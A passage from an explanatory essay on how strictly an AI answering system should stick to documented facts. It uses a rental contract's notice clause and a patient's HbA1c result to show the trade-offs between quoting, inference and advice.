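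Without such a review, a ban would leave the user with a list of separate findings. Few patients could tell which studies were more reliable or whether a difference between them mattered. A narrower rule could prevent some of the worst errors without removing the synthesis. For instance, the developer could require the system to preserve each source's stated level of certainty and to give the size of an effect only if a source contains it.

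### Quoting a contract and explaining a diagnosis

Strict restraint works well when a tenant asks what a rental contract requires before they move out. If the clause requires "at least two months' written notice", quoting it answers most of the question. A paraphrase that dropped "written" could cost the tenant money. If the contract has no such clause, the system should abstain. Strict restraint reduces usefulness more when the tenant asks, "Can I leave in June?", because the system has to apply the notice period to a date and check whether another clause makes an exception.

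A patient who asks what a test result means needs interpretation from the start. Suppose a laboratory report gives an HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, of 52 mmol/mol. A useful reply might contain these sentences:

| Sentence | Kind | Under a strict facts-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Your HbA1c is 52 mmol/mol. | Documented in the report | Allowed |
| A result of 48 mmol/mol or more is in the range for diabetes. | Documented in a medical guideline | Allowed if the system retrieves the guideline |
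| Your result is in that range. | Inference from both | Depends on whether the rule allows combining sources |
| Ask your doctor whether you need a second test to confirm it. | Advice | Excluded |

The strictest version would repeat a number the patient already has. Adding the guideline helps, but the patient still has to compare the two and decide what to do.

The system can still be strict about parts of this answer by copying the test result and any drug dose exactly, requiring high confidence for anything the patient might act on, and marking the comparison with the guideline as its own inference. The answer to the tenant's question about June likewise needs to quote the clauses exactly and clearly mark the conclusion about the date as an inference.
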